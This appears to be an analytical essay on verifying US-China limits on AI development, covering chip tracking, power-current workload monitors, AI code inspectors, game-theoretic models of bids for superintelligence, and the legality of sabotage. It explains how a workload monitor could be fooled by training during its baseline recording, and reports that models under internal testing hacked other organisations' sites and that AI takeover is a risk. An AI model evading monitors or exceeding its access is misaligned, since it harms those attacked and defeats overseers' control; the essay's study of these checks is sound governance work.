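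Tracking new production does not reveal chips that a government has already hidden. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and that smuggled chips leave no formal records. Military data centres are also a problem, because a government might still refuse to let a rival inspect them even if it had hidden nothing there.

Some places to hide a data center are more practical than others. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could in principle train a model underwater on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. But large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on repair, which is extremely difficult on the seabed, and satellites would have a good chance of detecting the construction. A data center in a disused mine would be much easier to maintain. It might be easier to detect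 once running, but a government could pass off its construction as mining.

### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know whether a company is using them to train a new model or to run an existing one, which engineers call inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an external sensor that measures the electric current flowing into an AI chip. He recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training or doing inference. He fitted a statistical model to the permitted activities so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the intervals that contained training, even when he tried five ways of disguising it. When he hid training between stretches of inference, the statistical model detected all 188 attempts, typically within three seconds.

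The monitor is most vulnerable while inspectors are recording permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor treats training as normal and can miss later violations without any sign of a problem.

False alarms are a problem here too. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate a data centre with a monitor on each of its 10,000 chips would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands of monitors at once. A real system would still need testing on whole data centres. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) avoids extra sensors by using readings that the chips already produce, but the operator controls the equipment that produces them.

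Another approach is to make forbidden training impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers take up very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently combine for a large training run. The equipment would need only minor changes. Inspectors would not have to see any code, but they would have to keep checking that nobody had added a faster cable between groups.

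Inspectors could also have the company declare what it had computed, then rerun a random sample and compare the results. Until recently, tiny rounding differences between computers made an exact comparison difficult. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that Nvidia chips can reproduce inference results exactly, as long as the software avoids one type of operation and the company records the hardware, the model and how it divided up the work. Inspectors could then use rounding differences to detect a company that lied about its set-up, because its numbers would differ slightly from theirs.

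However, the sample has to run on a computer that both sides trust. China wouldn't send its best models to an American computer, and the United States wouldn't accept results from a Chinese one. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted computer "a tall order". Something must also record the traffic to be checked. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture everything entering and leaving a cluster, but it offers only a schematic design.

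These methods are progressing more slowly than AI. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart described a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check its work. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but they wrote that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes the field as feasible in principle but unevenly mature.

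A crude alternative already works. If inspectors can't establish what a group of chips is doing, the operator can switch the chips off, and the inspectors can check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this in arguing that declared sites are a solvable problem. They think verification will fail first at undeclared sites. But a country that switches off its chips also loses the chatbots, medical research and everything else that runs on them, so each improvement in monitoring lets it keep more of these while complying.

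### AI inspectors and human witnesses

A limit on research would require inspectors to read code and records of experiments, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Scher suggests having an AI read this material instead and report only breaches, such as a new training method. Companies already use AI to review code for bugs, so part of the technology exists.

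The two governments would have to be sure that the AI had seen all the code, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was not helping to conceal a violation. They would also have to agree on which AI to use. Beijing would worry that an American model might favour American companies or pass on what it read, and Washington would have the same worries about a Chinese one. Arnold objects that such an inspector may not exist until after the dangerous progress it was supposed to detect.

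Whistleblowers could report violations without any new technology. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which gives informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. For AI, he suggests anonymous reporting channels and asylum for the informant's family. He estimates that tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them about their work.

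A large secret project would be very vulnerable to whistleblowers. If each of 1,000 staff independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99 per cent. With 50 staff, it would be 22 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them, but the chance of a report would still depend heavily on the size of the team.

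Automation could therefore remove most of the people who could reveal a violation. If AI did nearly all the research, a government might need only a few dozen people to run a project that would once have taken thousands. Scher notes, however, that inspectors could monitor AI researchers far more intrusively than human ones without raising the same privacy objections. But the inspectors would first have to find the AI systems, which are easy to copy.

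Whistleblowing may also work better against the United States than against China, where the government has more power to watch its citizens. If so, identical rules would give China more assurance than the United States, and American negotiators might want more physical inspections to make up for it.

### How quickly must inspectors find a breach?

Discovering a violation is useful only if there is still time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause agreed between a leading country and one six months behind. Both stop improving their AI models but keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, but if it starts two years into the pause, it needs only 5.7 months because it has many more chips by then.

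A shorter warning time requires more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the warning time falls below 6.9 months, which happens about 19 months into the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the two countries would have no reason to enter the agreement. Even 32 months is well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test.

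Gan chose the payoffs and many of the other numbers for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. He also counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the risk of revealing secrets or targets. But the mechanism is convincing. In his model, the warning time would stop shrinking if the two countries also stopped adding chips, though they would lose the other uses of those extra chips.

### Could verification come first?

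Much of the preparation doesn't require a treaty. Barnett argues that governments should start tracking chips now, while most are in relatively few large data centres, even if they never decide to restrain AI. Waiting could make monitoring harder, because more efficient methods let developers do more with smaller sites. He cites estimates that efficiency grows between threefold and sixtyfold a year. Engineers are also learning to spread training over many sites. Barnett thinks the spread of chips would be difficult to reverse, and progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse.

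Governments could also pay for the missing technology and test it domestically. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects with companies, and contests in which experts try to defeat the proposed methods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial audits in which inspectors open randomly chosen racks of chips to check the monitors for tampering. Such trials might reassure companies that are worried about their secrets. The same worry led American drug companies to lobby against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s.

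However, neither Beijing nor Washington will trust a sensor developed in the other's country. Engineers from both countries would need to take the same device apart and agree that it had no hidden functions. They could do this on an ordinary server containing no secrets, before either government had accepted any limit on AI. Bessent has said the official dialogue should cover methods for testing models, and sensors would fit on the same agenda.

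Inspectors would probably have to wait for an agreement before entering the real data centres. A government that let them in earlier would expose its secrets and its most attractive targets without getting any restraint from its rival in return. It could make a smaller offer, such as a count of the chips at one commercial site, and see whether the other side matched it. Each government could then check whether the other's figures for its site were honest, but would still know nothing about the other's military sites.

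## Would a state that expects to win agree to hold back?

Washington could use inspections to check whether Beijing was keeping an agreement, but it would first have to want one. If it expects to build superintelligence first and keep most of the benefits, it may prefer to risk competing. Its decision would depend on how much it could gain, the risk of losing control of the system, and what it expects Beijing to do.

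### A bid as a gamble

A simple model shows how these considerations fit together. Its numbers are only illustrations. Suppose rivals stop a bid with probability q, which costs the bidder C. If they don't stop it, the bidder keeps control of its superintelligence with probability a and gains a prize worth V. Otherwise it loses control and suffers a loss of L. On average, the bid is worth:

(1 − q)[aV − (1 − a)L] − qC

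Suppose that keeping control of a superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, losing control is worth −100, and having its bid stopped is worth −10. A government that is 80 per cent confident of keeping control values an undisturbed bid at 60 (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100). If its rivals have a probability q of stopping the bid, the value falls to 60 − 70q. If holding back is worth 0, the government will hold back only when q is at least 60/70, or about 0.86, so its rivals would have to stop six bids in every seven. At 50 per cent confidence, an undisturbed bid is worth 0, and any chance of being stopped makes its value negative.

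Both results assume that the rival holds back too. Suppose instead that the rival may make its own bid, so that holding back is worth −20. At 80 per cent confidence, no threat to stop the bid would deter the government, because even a bid that is certain to fail is worth −10, which is better than holding back.

This is too pessimistic if the rival could still make a bid after wrecking the government's project. The government would then suffer both losses, 30 in all, and a q of about 0.89 would deter it. The table gives the smallest q that deters a bid under each assumption:

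| Confidence of keeping control | Value of an undisturbed bid | Rival is sure to hold back | Rival may bid, but not after stopping this bid | Rival may bid in any case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 0.89 | No threat is enough | 0.91 |
| 80% | 60 | 0.86 | No threat is enough | 0.89 |
| 60% | 20 | 0.67 | No threat is enough | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0 | Any chance | No threat is enough | 0.67 |

A government's confidence that it could control superintelligence and its trust in its rival therefore matter as much as the threat. A much weaker threat will deter it if it becomes less confident of control, but even a very strong threat may not deter it if it comes to suspect its rival.

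Recent accidents could change what governments believe about control. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they were testing internally had hacked other organisations' sites, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The think tank wants American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on OpenAI's case, an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Helen Toner of Georgetown University calls that attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. But officials could also be reassured that both companies paused training, strengthened their safeguards and largely carried on.

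Some people who favour racing expect more capable models to help researchers make AI safe. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. They also list five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI that nobody intended. Only the first is mainly an engineering problem, so a government that trusts its engineers completely may still be overconfident. If the five risks were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of avoiding them all would be only 77 per cent.

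### When holding back costs as much as being stopped

Rehman and his RAND colleagues argued that a government loses about as much by halting a project as by having a rival destroy it. If so, holding back is worth −10 in the model, the same as being stopped by a rival, and q no longer affects the decision. The government will make a bid whenever it values an undisturbed attempt at more than −10. With these numbers, it does so if it is more than 45 per cent confident of keeping control, however good its rivals are at sabotage.

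This is a strong objection to a complete halt in AI development, but a weaker one to a narrow ban on intelligence recursion. A company that obeyed such a ban would keep its data centres and customers, whereas sabotage might deprive it of both.

The extra losses that Hendrycks and Khoja expect a racing state to face would raise C, which is what a state loses in the model if it is stopped. If C were 60 instead of 10, a government with 80 per cent confidence would hold back once its rivals had an even chance of stopping it. But a wrecked project alone may not be that large a loss, so rivals would probably also have to threaten punishment.

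If sabotage only delays a project by six months and the project then succeeds, the bid does not count as stopped in the model, so q may be much lower than the number of successful attacks suggests. Abecassis of MIRI also doubts that either power would accept inferiority. China wants to match or overtake the United States in science and technology, while some Americans want to use AI to defend Western values against a rising China.

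### How much is the prize worth?

Restraint is easier if the prize is smaller than governments imagine. If the在value of winning (V) were 50 instead of 100, a government 80 per cent confident of winning would hold back once the chance of being stopped (q) reached 0.67. If V were 25, any chance of being stopped would be enough.

Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons to doubt that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the others. AI may keep improving steadily, without a jump that leaves everyone else behind. China could probably steal an American model, which is only a set of files. And a country that fell behind in AI could probably still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

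Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a decisive advantage may require a very long lead. If AI capability had thirty levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They cite research suggesting that more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which would make it easier to catch up with the frontier than to push it forward. A country could still turn a short lead into a long one through recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to build better AI. But they think this would also make the country more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no government would have the advantage.

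The political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest case that nuclear weapons limit what a state would gain by winning, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He notes that North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it because it could destroy American or allied cities without first defeating an army. A country that AI made enormously rich would have the same problem with nuclear-armed rivals.

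To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, and Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds of success. The rival could also add decoys or move its weapons at random. If it faced a perfect missile defence, it could smuggle bombs into the other country in advance. Fearon allows that AI might help a state seize territory that its rival cared less about, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could matter.

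Hendrycks and Khoja, who think superintelligence might end nuclear deterrence, worry less about any one weapon than about a state that could keep inventing new ones faster than its rivals could respond. Fearon's argument is more convincing about invasion than about the other things a winner might do. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, expects the winner to be strong enough to limit or shut down a rival's AI programme, which might not require conquest. Fearon would answer that a nuclear power can resist coercion over its vital interests, but the rival would have to decide that its AI programme was worth risking nuclear war.

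If the lead at the finish is small, though, the follower also has less reason to attack. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney wrote that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, so if both sides were confident that the gap would stay small, they would have less incentive to sabotage each other. Believing that the prize is small would weaken both the temptation to bid and the threat of sabotage that deters a bid. It would support restraint only if it weakened the temptation more than the threat.

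Mazarr acknowledges that perceptions could outweigh all of this. Bessent told the *Wall Street Journal* that "it's game over" if America doesn't win in AI, according to the article *MAD problem*. A government that believes this will act as though V were enormous.

In July 2026 RAND suggested that a country could lose the sprint to advanced AI and still pull ahead later if it was better at withstanding the accidents and disruptions that followed. A government that planned for this could accept coming second.

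### If the other side might race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe the race as a game between two states, each of which can race or hold back. They begin with the payoffs that someone who favours racing would assume. They then lower the value of a race between both states because of its risks, and lower the value of racing alone because the prize may be overrated:

| One state's payoff | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
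|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the last row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the sense that racing no longer always does better. A state that races gets 3 if its rival holds back, the same as if it had held back itself, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing never does worse, so on these payoffs even a slight suspicion that the rival will race is enough to justify it.

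Their case for restraint therefore depends on two of their other claims. The first is that by racing, a state may convince its rival that racing is necessary, and so bring about the danger it feared. The second is that cooperation has benefits of its own, such as joint work on safety. If these benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a state would do better to hold back as long as its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

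The Trump administration sees almost no chance that China would hold back. On 8 September 2026 Bessent said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress suggests that, on an optimistic reading, Chinese cooperation could change his answer, though on a pessimistic reading he would find another reason not to pause.

### What the leader and the follower would sign

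The United States' lead over China is smaller in models than in chips. Wildeford and Delaney put China's models about six months behind in 2025. The American lead on the Arena benchmark was narrow in March 2026, but that comparison excludes unreleased models, so the real gap may be larger.

The shortage of chips limits what China could do with a stolen or copied model. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might be unable to compete even with the same models as the United States. If the two countries had identical AI researchers, the one with ten times as many chips could run roughly ten times as many copies.

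The leader and the follower would therefore want different rules:

| Rule | What the leader gives up | What the follower gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop where they are | Further progress, but it stays ahead | Its chance to catch up |
| Both stay below the leader's present level | Its lead, once the follower reaches that level | Little at first |
| Neither starts a recursion | Its best chance of pulling far ahead | Little, if it is not yet able to start one |
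| Both improve at the same limited speed | Some progress, but it may stay ahead | Its chance to overtake by a sudden leap |

Amodei, of Anthropic, has proposed that the United States and its adversaries agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thinks slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice "relatively little strategic advantage". This may help him persuade Washington, but a Chinese negotiator could take it as a reason to refuse, because if the leader gives up little of its advantage, the follower stays behind.

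Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior power. Officials remember the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century, and they fear a deal that would slow China down or keep it in second place. A ban on recursion might suit them better than a freeze, since the United States would probably have to stop first. But the ban would look less fair to Beijing if the United States could still use its extra chips for everything else.

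China may also care less about winning a race to superintelligence. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. A government that thought superintelligence was far off would give up little by promising not to seek it, though it might wonder why the Americans were so eager for the promise.

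American agreement looks harder to secure. Mazarr writes that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. Delaney puts the chance that Chinese pressure would slow the United States at about 25 per cent, the product of three estimates. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China expects American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that it would then attack American AI projects hard enough to delay them by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war.

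The estimates are his personal judgement, and a small change in each would alter the total considerably. If each step were 80 per cent likely, the total would be 51 per cent. His reasons are more useful than the total. He argues that the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that a president could present a slowdown as a response to America's own safety worries, so that it did not look like surrender. China would also have to slow down, because sabotaging American projects while racing ahead with its own would invite retaliation. But hawks in Washington might treat any concession as weakness, or officials might think China was bluffing.

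Delaney also thinks a follower that expects to catch up soon may see no need for sabotage. China's confidence that it can copy the leader could therefore keep it from attacking, without persuading either country to sign an agreement. He thinks a country with no prospect of competing, such as Russia, has more reason to disrupt the race. Any agreement between the two leading countries would have to survive Russian attempts to sabotage them both.

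### Companies that gain from racing

In the United States, private companies are racing to build superintelligence, and they may weigh the possible harm differently from a government. A company's investors get much of the profit if its AI succeeds, while people outside the company bear most of the harm if it fails. Suppose a company counted only a tenth of the loss in the model. If it were 50 per cent confident of keeping control, an undisturbed bid would be worth 45 to it, and it would hold back only if q, the chance of being stopped, were at least 0.82. A government with the same confidence that counted the whole loss would hold back if there were any chance of being stopped. The difference shrinks if the loss is human extinction, since the investors would die too.

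Companies also have commercial reasons to hurry. In September 2026, ABC News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for public share sales that could break records, though OpenAI had ruled one out for that year while it worked on safety. A company that slowed down alone might lose customers and staff to its competitors without making the world much safer.

Many people inside these companies want help escaping this position. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. The signatories, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Kaplan of Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research.

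In September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the principles for legislation that Amodei proposes in his second essay on the subject, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A law would solve part of the companies' problem, because an American company that obeyed it would not lose ground to other American companies, though it would still worry about Chinese ones.

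These calls make an agreement more plausible, since a government trying to restrain its companies would face less resistance from them. The calls are weaker evidence that the companies would accept a heavy loss, because each leader wants a slowdown that also applies to competitors, and a company that is already ahead might gain from one.

Rivals who agree to hold back can also fall foul of competition law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman had said that companies need not wait for one. Whatever the courts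 decide, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against promising anything to a competitor. If the government imposed the limit, the companies would not need to agree on one.

The US government has already shown that it can stop American companies from offering their models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also agreed to a limited release of GPT-5.6. A president who signed an agreement with China could therefore probably make American companies obey it, at least for a while. But the order removed finished models from the market for less than three weeks. A limit on recursion would have to apply inside laboratories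 and last for years, which would give companies much longer to lobby against it.

Beijing has asked for evidence of this kind. In late August, Chinese state television published a commentary that many observers took as a list of conditions for talks on AI. In it, the broadcaster demanded that the United States first prove that any rules were equally effective against American companies, and singled out Anthropic. The Center for American Progress considers this condition mostly met because the administration has restricted American models but not Chinese open models. That assessment is generous, since the administration has kept its licensing framework secret and the broadcaster also asked for independent audits, which an Illinois law will not require until January 2028.

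Governments could also make restraint profitable for companies. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for distinguishing military AI from civilian AI. Companies that joined could charge governments higher prices, keep access to valuable markets and get state help with the cost of complying. Governments could offer the same rewards to companies that stayed out of a recursion, although the proposed cartel would not itself ban superintelligence.

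### Paying a state to hold back

The calculations so far have assumed that holding back is worth zero at best. Suppose instead that two powers agree to go slowly, build superintelligence together later and split the prize equally, and that the extra time raises their chance of keeping control to 95 per cent. The expected value for each is then 42.5 (0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 100). A government that was 80 per cent confident of keeping control if it built superintelligence alone would now hold back if its rivals had more than a one-in-four chance of stopping its bid. Without the agreement, that chance would have to be more than six in seven.

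The government has to believe that it would receive its share. If it gave the plan only an even chance of working and expected nothing if it failed, its rivals would need a 55 per cent chance of stopping its bid. That is still much easier to achieve than 86 per cent, so even a doubtful offer of shared benefits could make the government much more willing to hold back.

The most valuable promises are also the hardest to believe, because nobody could force the United States to share if it won a decisive advantage. Delaney suggests that it could give its AI rules that forbid helping to overthrow foreign governments and require the AI to block attempts to build a replacement without this safeguard. He expects Washington to be reluctant to bind itself so tightly. He also thinks a dominant United States might leave China alone because it would lose trade in a confrontation and have to divert resources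 from its own growth. China would have to rely on that calculation not changing.

Benefits that arrive before anyone has a decisive advantage are easier to trust. The two sides could exchange them in instalments, so that either could stop if the other broke its word. Karl Mueller of RAND, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, includes technology-sharing agreements among the rewards that could make a rival prefer the status quo to an attack. Abecassis wants researchers to study how assurances of shared benefits could accompany threats. Fearon also sees a common interest in keeping AI-designed biological weapons away from terrorists, which would benefit both countries without either having to compensate the other.

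The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their latest methods for controlling AI. It thinks the United States might gain from publishing some of its own even if China didn't reciprocate, because an uncontrolled Chinese model would endanger Americans too. But better methods of control also make a bid more attractive. In the model, a government whose confidence rose from 50 to 80 per cent would go from holding back at the slightest threat to holding back only if its rivals could stop six bids in seven. The two countries would be wise to share these methods as part of an agreement on restraint rather than in place of one.

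China would probably value chips more than research papers, but it could also use the chips in a bid for superintelligence. The United States could instead offer access to models running in American data centres, for use in medicine or science, and withdraw that access if China broke the agreement. China would then depend on American technology, which its security officials have been trying to avoid.

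## Can restraint that rests on threats become an accepted rule?

Threats and payments restrain a government only as long as it calculates that a bid isn't worth making. A government that forbears only because it expects sabotage can make a bid as soon as it has better defences or a weaker rival. But a government that thinks a bid would be wrong has a reason to hold back even when it could get away with one. Two governments of this kind would need much less enforcement to keep an agreement.

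### From fear to obligation

Barnett and Scher describe how fear of interference might lead governments to police themselves and avoid provocative AI development without cooperating with anyone. After ten years, an outsider might think the United States and China had a norm, but removing the threat would show whether they did. If American engineers made a data centre immune to Chinese sabotage and the US government at once approved the training run it had been putting off, only fear had been holding it back. It would have accepted a rule if it still refused and told the company that nobody should attempt such a thing.

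Restraint that begins as fear of attack could become an obligation through the reasons officials give for it. A president who blocks a training run has to tell the company why. Admitting that China would attack is humiliating, so the president may prefer to say that nobody should build an AI that might escape, which is a respectable reason and applies to America's own projects as well as China's. Later officials might accept that reason and forget the threat. This is a guess, though it fits Finnemore and Sikkink's account of norms that people eventually stop arguing about. It also depends on the government fearing that it would lose control of the AI, because only that fear is a reason against both its own bid and its rival's.

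Threats can also have the opposite effect, because a government that gives way to one may conclude that it was bullied.

### Who is the aggressor?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja quote the phrase and reply that the state pursuing total dominance through superintelligence is the one acting unilaterally and coercively. A rival that threatens its project is defending itself and trying to keep some balance of power. They add that a bid for superintelligence could be considered an act of war. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

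Both descriptions can be true. Self-defence is often unilateral and coercive, and people accept it because somebody else attacked first. The disagreement is about whether building superintelligence amounts to an attack. Building it looks more like arming, since the builder has not yet harmed anyone and may not intend to. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a victim who waited for the harm could no longer respond. That is a serious reason to act early, but it rests on what the builder could do. Governments have used the same reasoning to justify preventive wars against neighbours that were merely growing stronger.

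The reasoning also has to hold for both countries. If a bid is aggression, Beijing would be justified in sabotaging an American laboratory that makes one, and Washington would have to accept that its own company was the aggressor. Bessent's remarks suggest that it would not, since he describes the American lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chinese officials could say the same about a project meant to catch up. Each government would then see its own bid as defensive and the other's sabotage as the first act of aggression.

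Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to adapt to strategic realities. They write that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They expect wariness of superintelligence, and acceptance of efforts to disrupt it, to grow as national security officials grasp the danger. Governments would then have little difficulty justifying sabotage at home and abroad.

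They predict two changes, and one could happen without the other. Governments might agree that nobody should bid for superintelligence and still deny that any of them may attack a state that does. The comparison with mutual assured destruction doesn't settle whether they would accept such attacks. Governments learned to live with the danger of nuclear annihilation because they could not escape it, which is different from granting anyone a right to carry it out.

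### What the law allows now

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the "threat or use of force" against another state, unless the target consents, the Security Council authorises force, or a state is defending itself against an armed attack under Article 51. A state that claims self-defence must report to the Council, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses that the state that used force bears the burden of justifying it. Since the United States and China each have a veto, the Council will not authorise an attack on either. A saboteur that used force against either would therefore have to plead self-defence, unless the target had consented in advance.

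The ban on threats matters for MAIM because deterrence relies on threats. If bombing a Chinese data centre would be unlawful, so would threatening to bomb it. Governments make unlawful threats anyway, but diplomats who wanted to write such a threat into an agreement would first need a lawful basis for the attack.

Lawyers disagree about how early a state may defend itself. Mary Ellen O'Connell of the University of Notre Dame says in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that pre-emptive strikes are always illegal without the Council's authority. Others accept anticipatory self-defence, in which a state strikes first because an attack is imminent. The usual test comes from a nineteenth-century dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters. It requires the need to act to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no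 moment for deliberation". An opinion article in The Statesman, an Indian newspaper, notes that the United States has long read "imminent" more loosely where weapons of mass destruction are involved. But most states reject preventive self-defence, in which a state attacks a danger that is still developing.

Bombing a laboratory to stop a bid for superintelligence would usually be preventive. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing in 2024 about AI research in general, and an intelligence recursion would be more alarming. But even then, an attack would happen only if the project succeeded and its government decided to use the result against its rival. If the danger is loss of control,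 self-defence fits even less well, because no state would be planning an attack.

A looser version of imminence would better support Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, it told the Council that this was "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. On this view, a state may strike when it is about to lose its last chance to prevent an attack, even if the attack is some way off. A rival watching a recursion might have only one such chance. But Israel could also point to Iran's public calls for its annihilation, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja would have to infer a hostile purpose from the bid itself. Neither government can see clearly into the other's laboratories, so an anxious one could believe at almost any time that it was about to lose its last chance.

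Much sabotage would fall short of force. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning, in which a saboteur corrupts the material a rival uses to train its models, is unlikely to count as force. The rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, would still apply. Whether an operation breaks that rule depends on the saboteur's purpose. One meant to dictate China's policy on AI might break it, while one that only slowed a project might not. Corn and Jensen think that carefully designed cyber operations could be lawful, and they compare sabotage to espionage, which international law does not forbid as such.

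This creates a difficulty for MAIM, because deterrence works best when the saboteur makes a clear demand and can do enough damage to enforce it, but making demands and doing more damage also make sabotage legally riskier.

### Why secret sabotage makes poor precedent

International law can change through custom as well as by treaty. A new custom develops only when states generally follow a practice in the belief that the law allows or requires it. Covert sabotage is poor evidence of such a practice or belief. Other governments cannot accept or reject a practice they don't know about, and a government that denies an operation cannot also defend its right to carry it out.

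Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, is the best-known example. The United States and Israel, which most experts believe built it, have never officially claimed it or offered a legal defence. Many lawyers consider the attack a use of force, but Corn and Jensen report that no state has said so. The silence might mean that governments tolerate such attacks, or only that Iran was embarrassed and other states wanted to keep their options open.

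Corn and Jensen trace peacetime sabotage back much further. In 1916, before the United States had entered the First World War, German agents blew up munitions in New York harbour to keep them from Germany's enemies. In the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software. Governments have carried out operations like these for more than a century without establishing a right to do so. AI sabotage could easily become, like espionage, a common practice that nobody proposes to legalise. That might be enough to sustain MAIM, but it would give diplomats very little to codify.

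An open attack sets a better precedent than a covert one, because the attacker has to explain itself and other governments have to respond. But it is also much more escalatory, so states would have to risk a war to find out whether others accepted the rule.

### What the attacks on nuclear programmes established

Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt. They compare MAIM to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme, so attacks of that kind are a fair test of their expectation.

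| Attack | Did the attackers defend it as lawful? | How other states reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Yes, as self-defence | The Security Council condemned it unanimously |
| Israel on a Syrian site, 2007 | No, Israel stayed silent for years | Less formal censure than in 1981 |
| Stuxnet on Iran's centrifuges, discovered in 2010 | No, nobody officially claimed it | No state called it a use of force |
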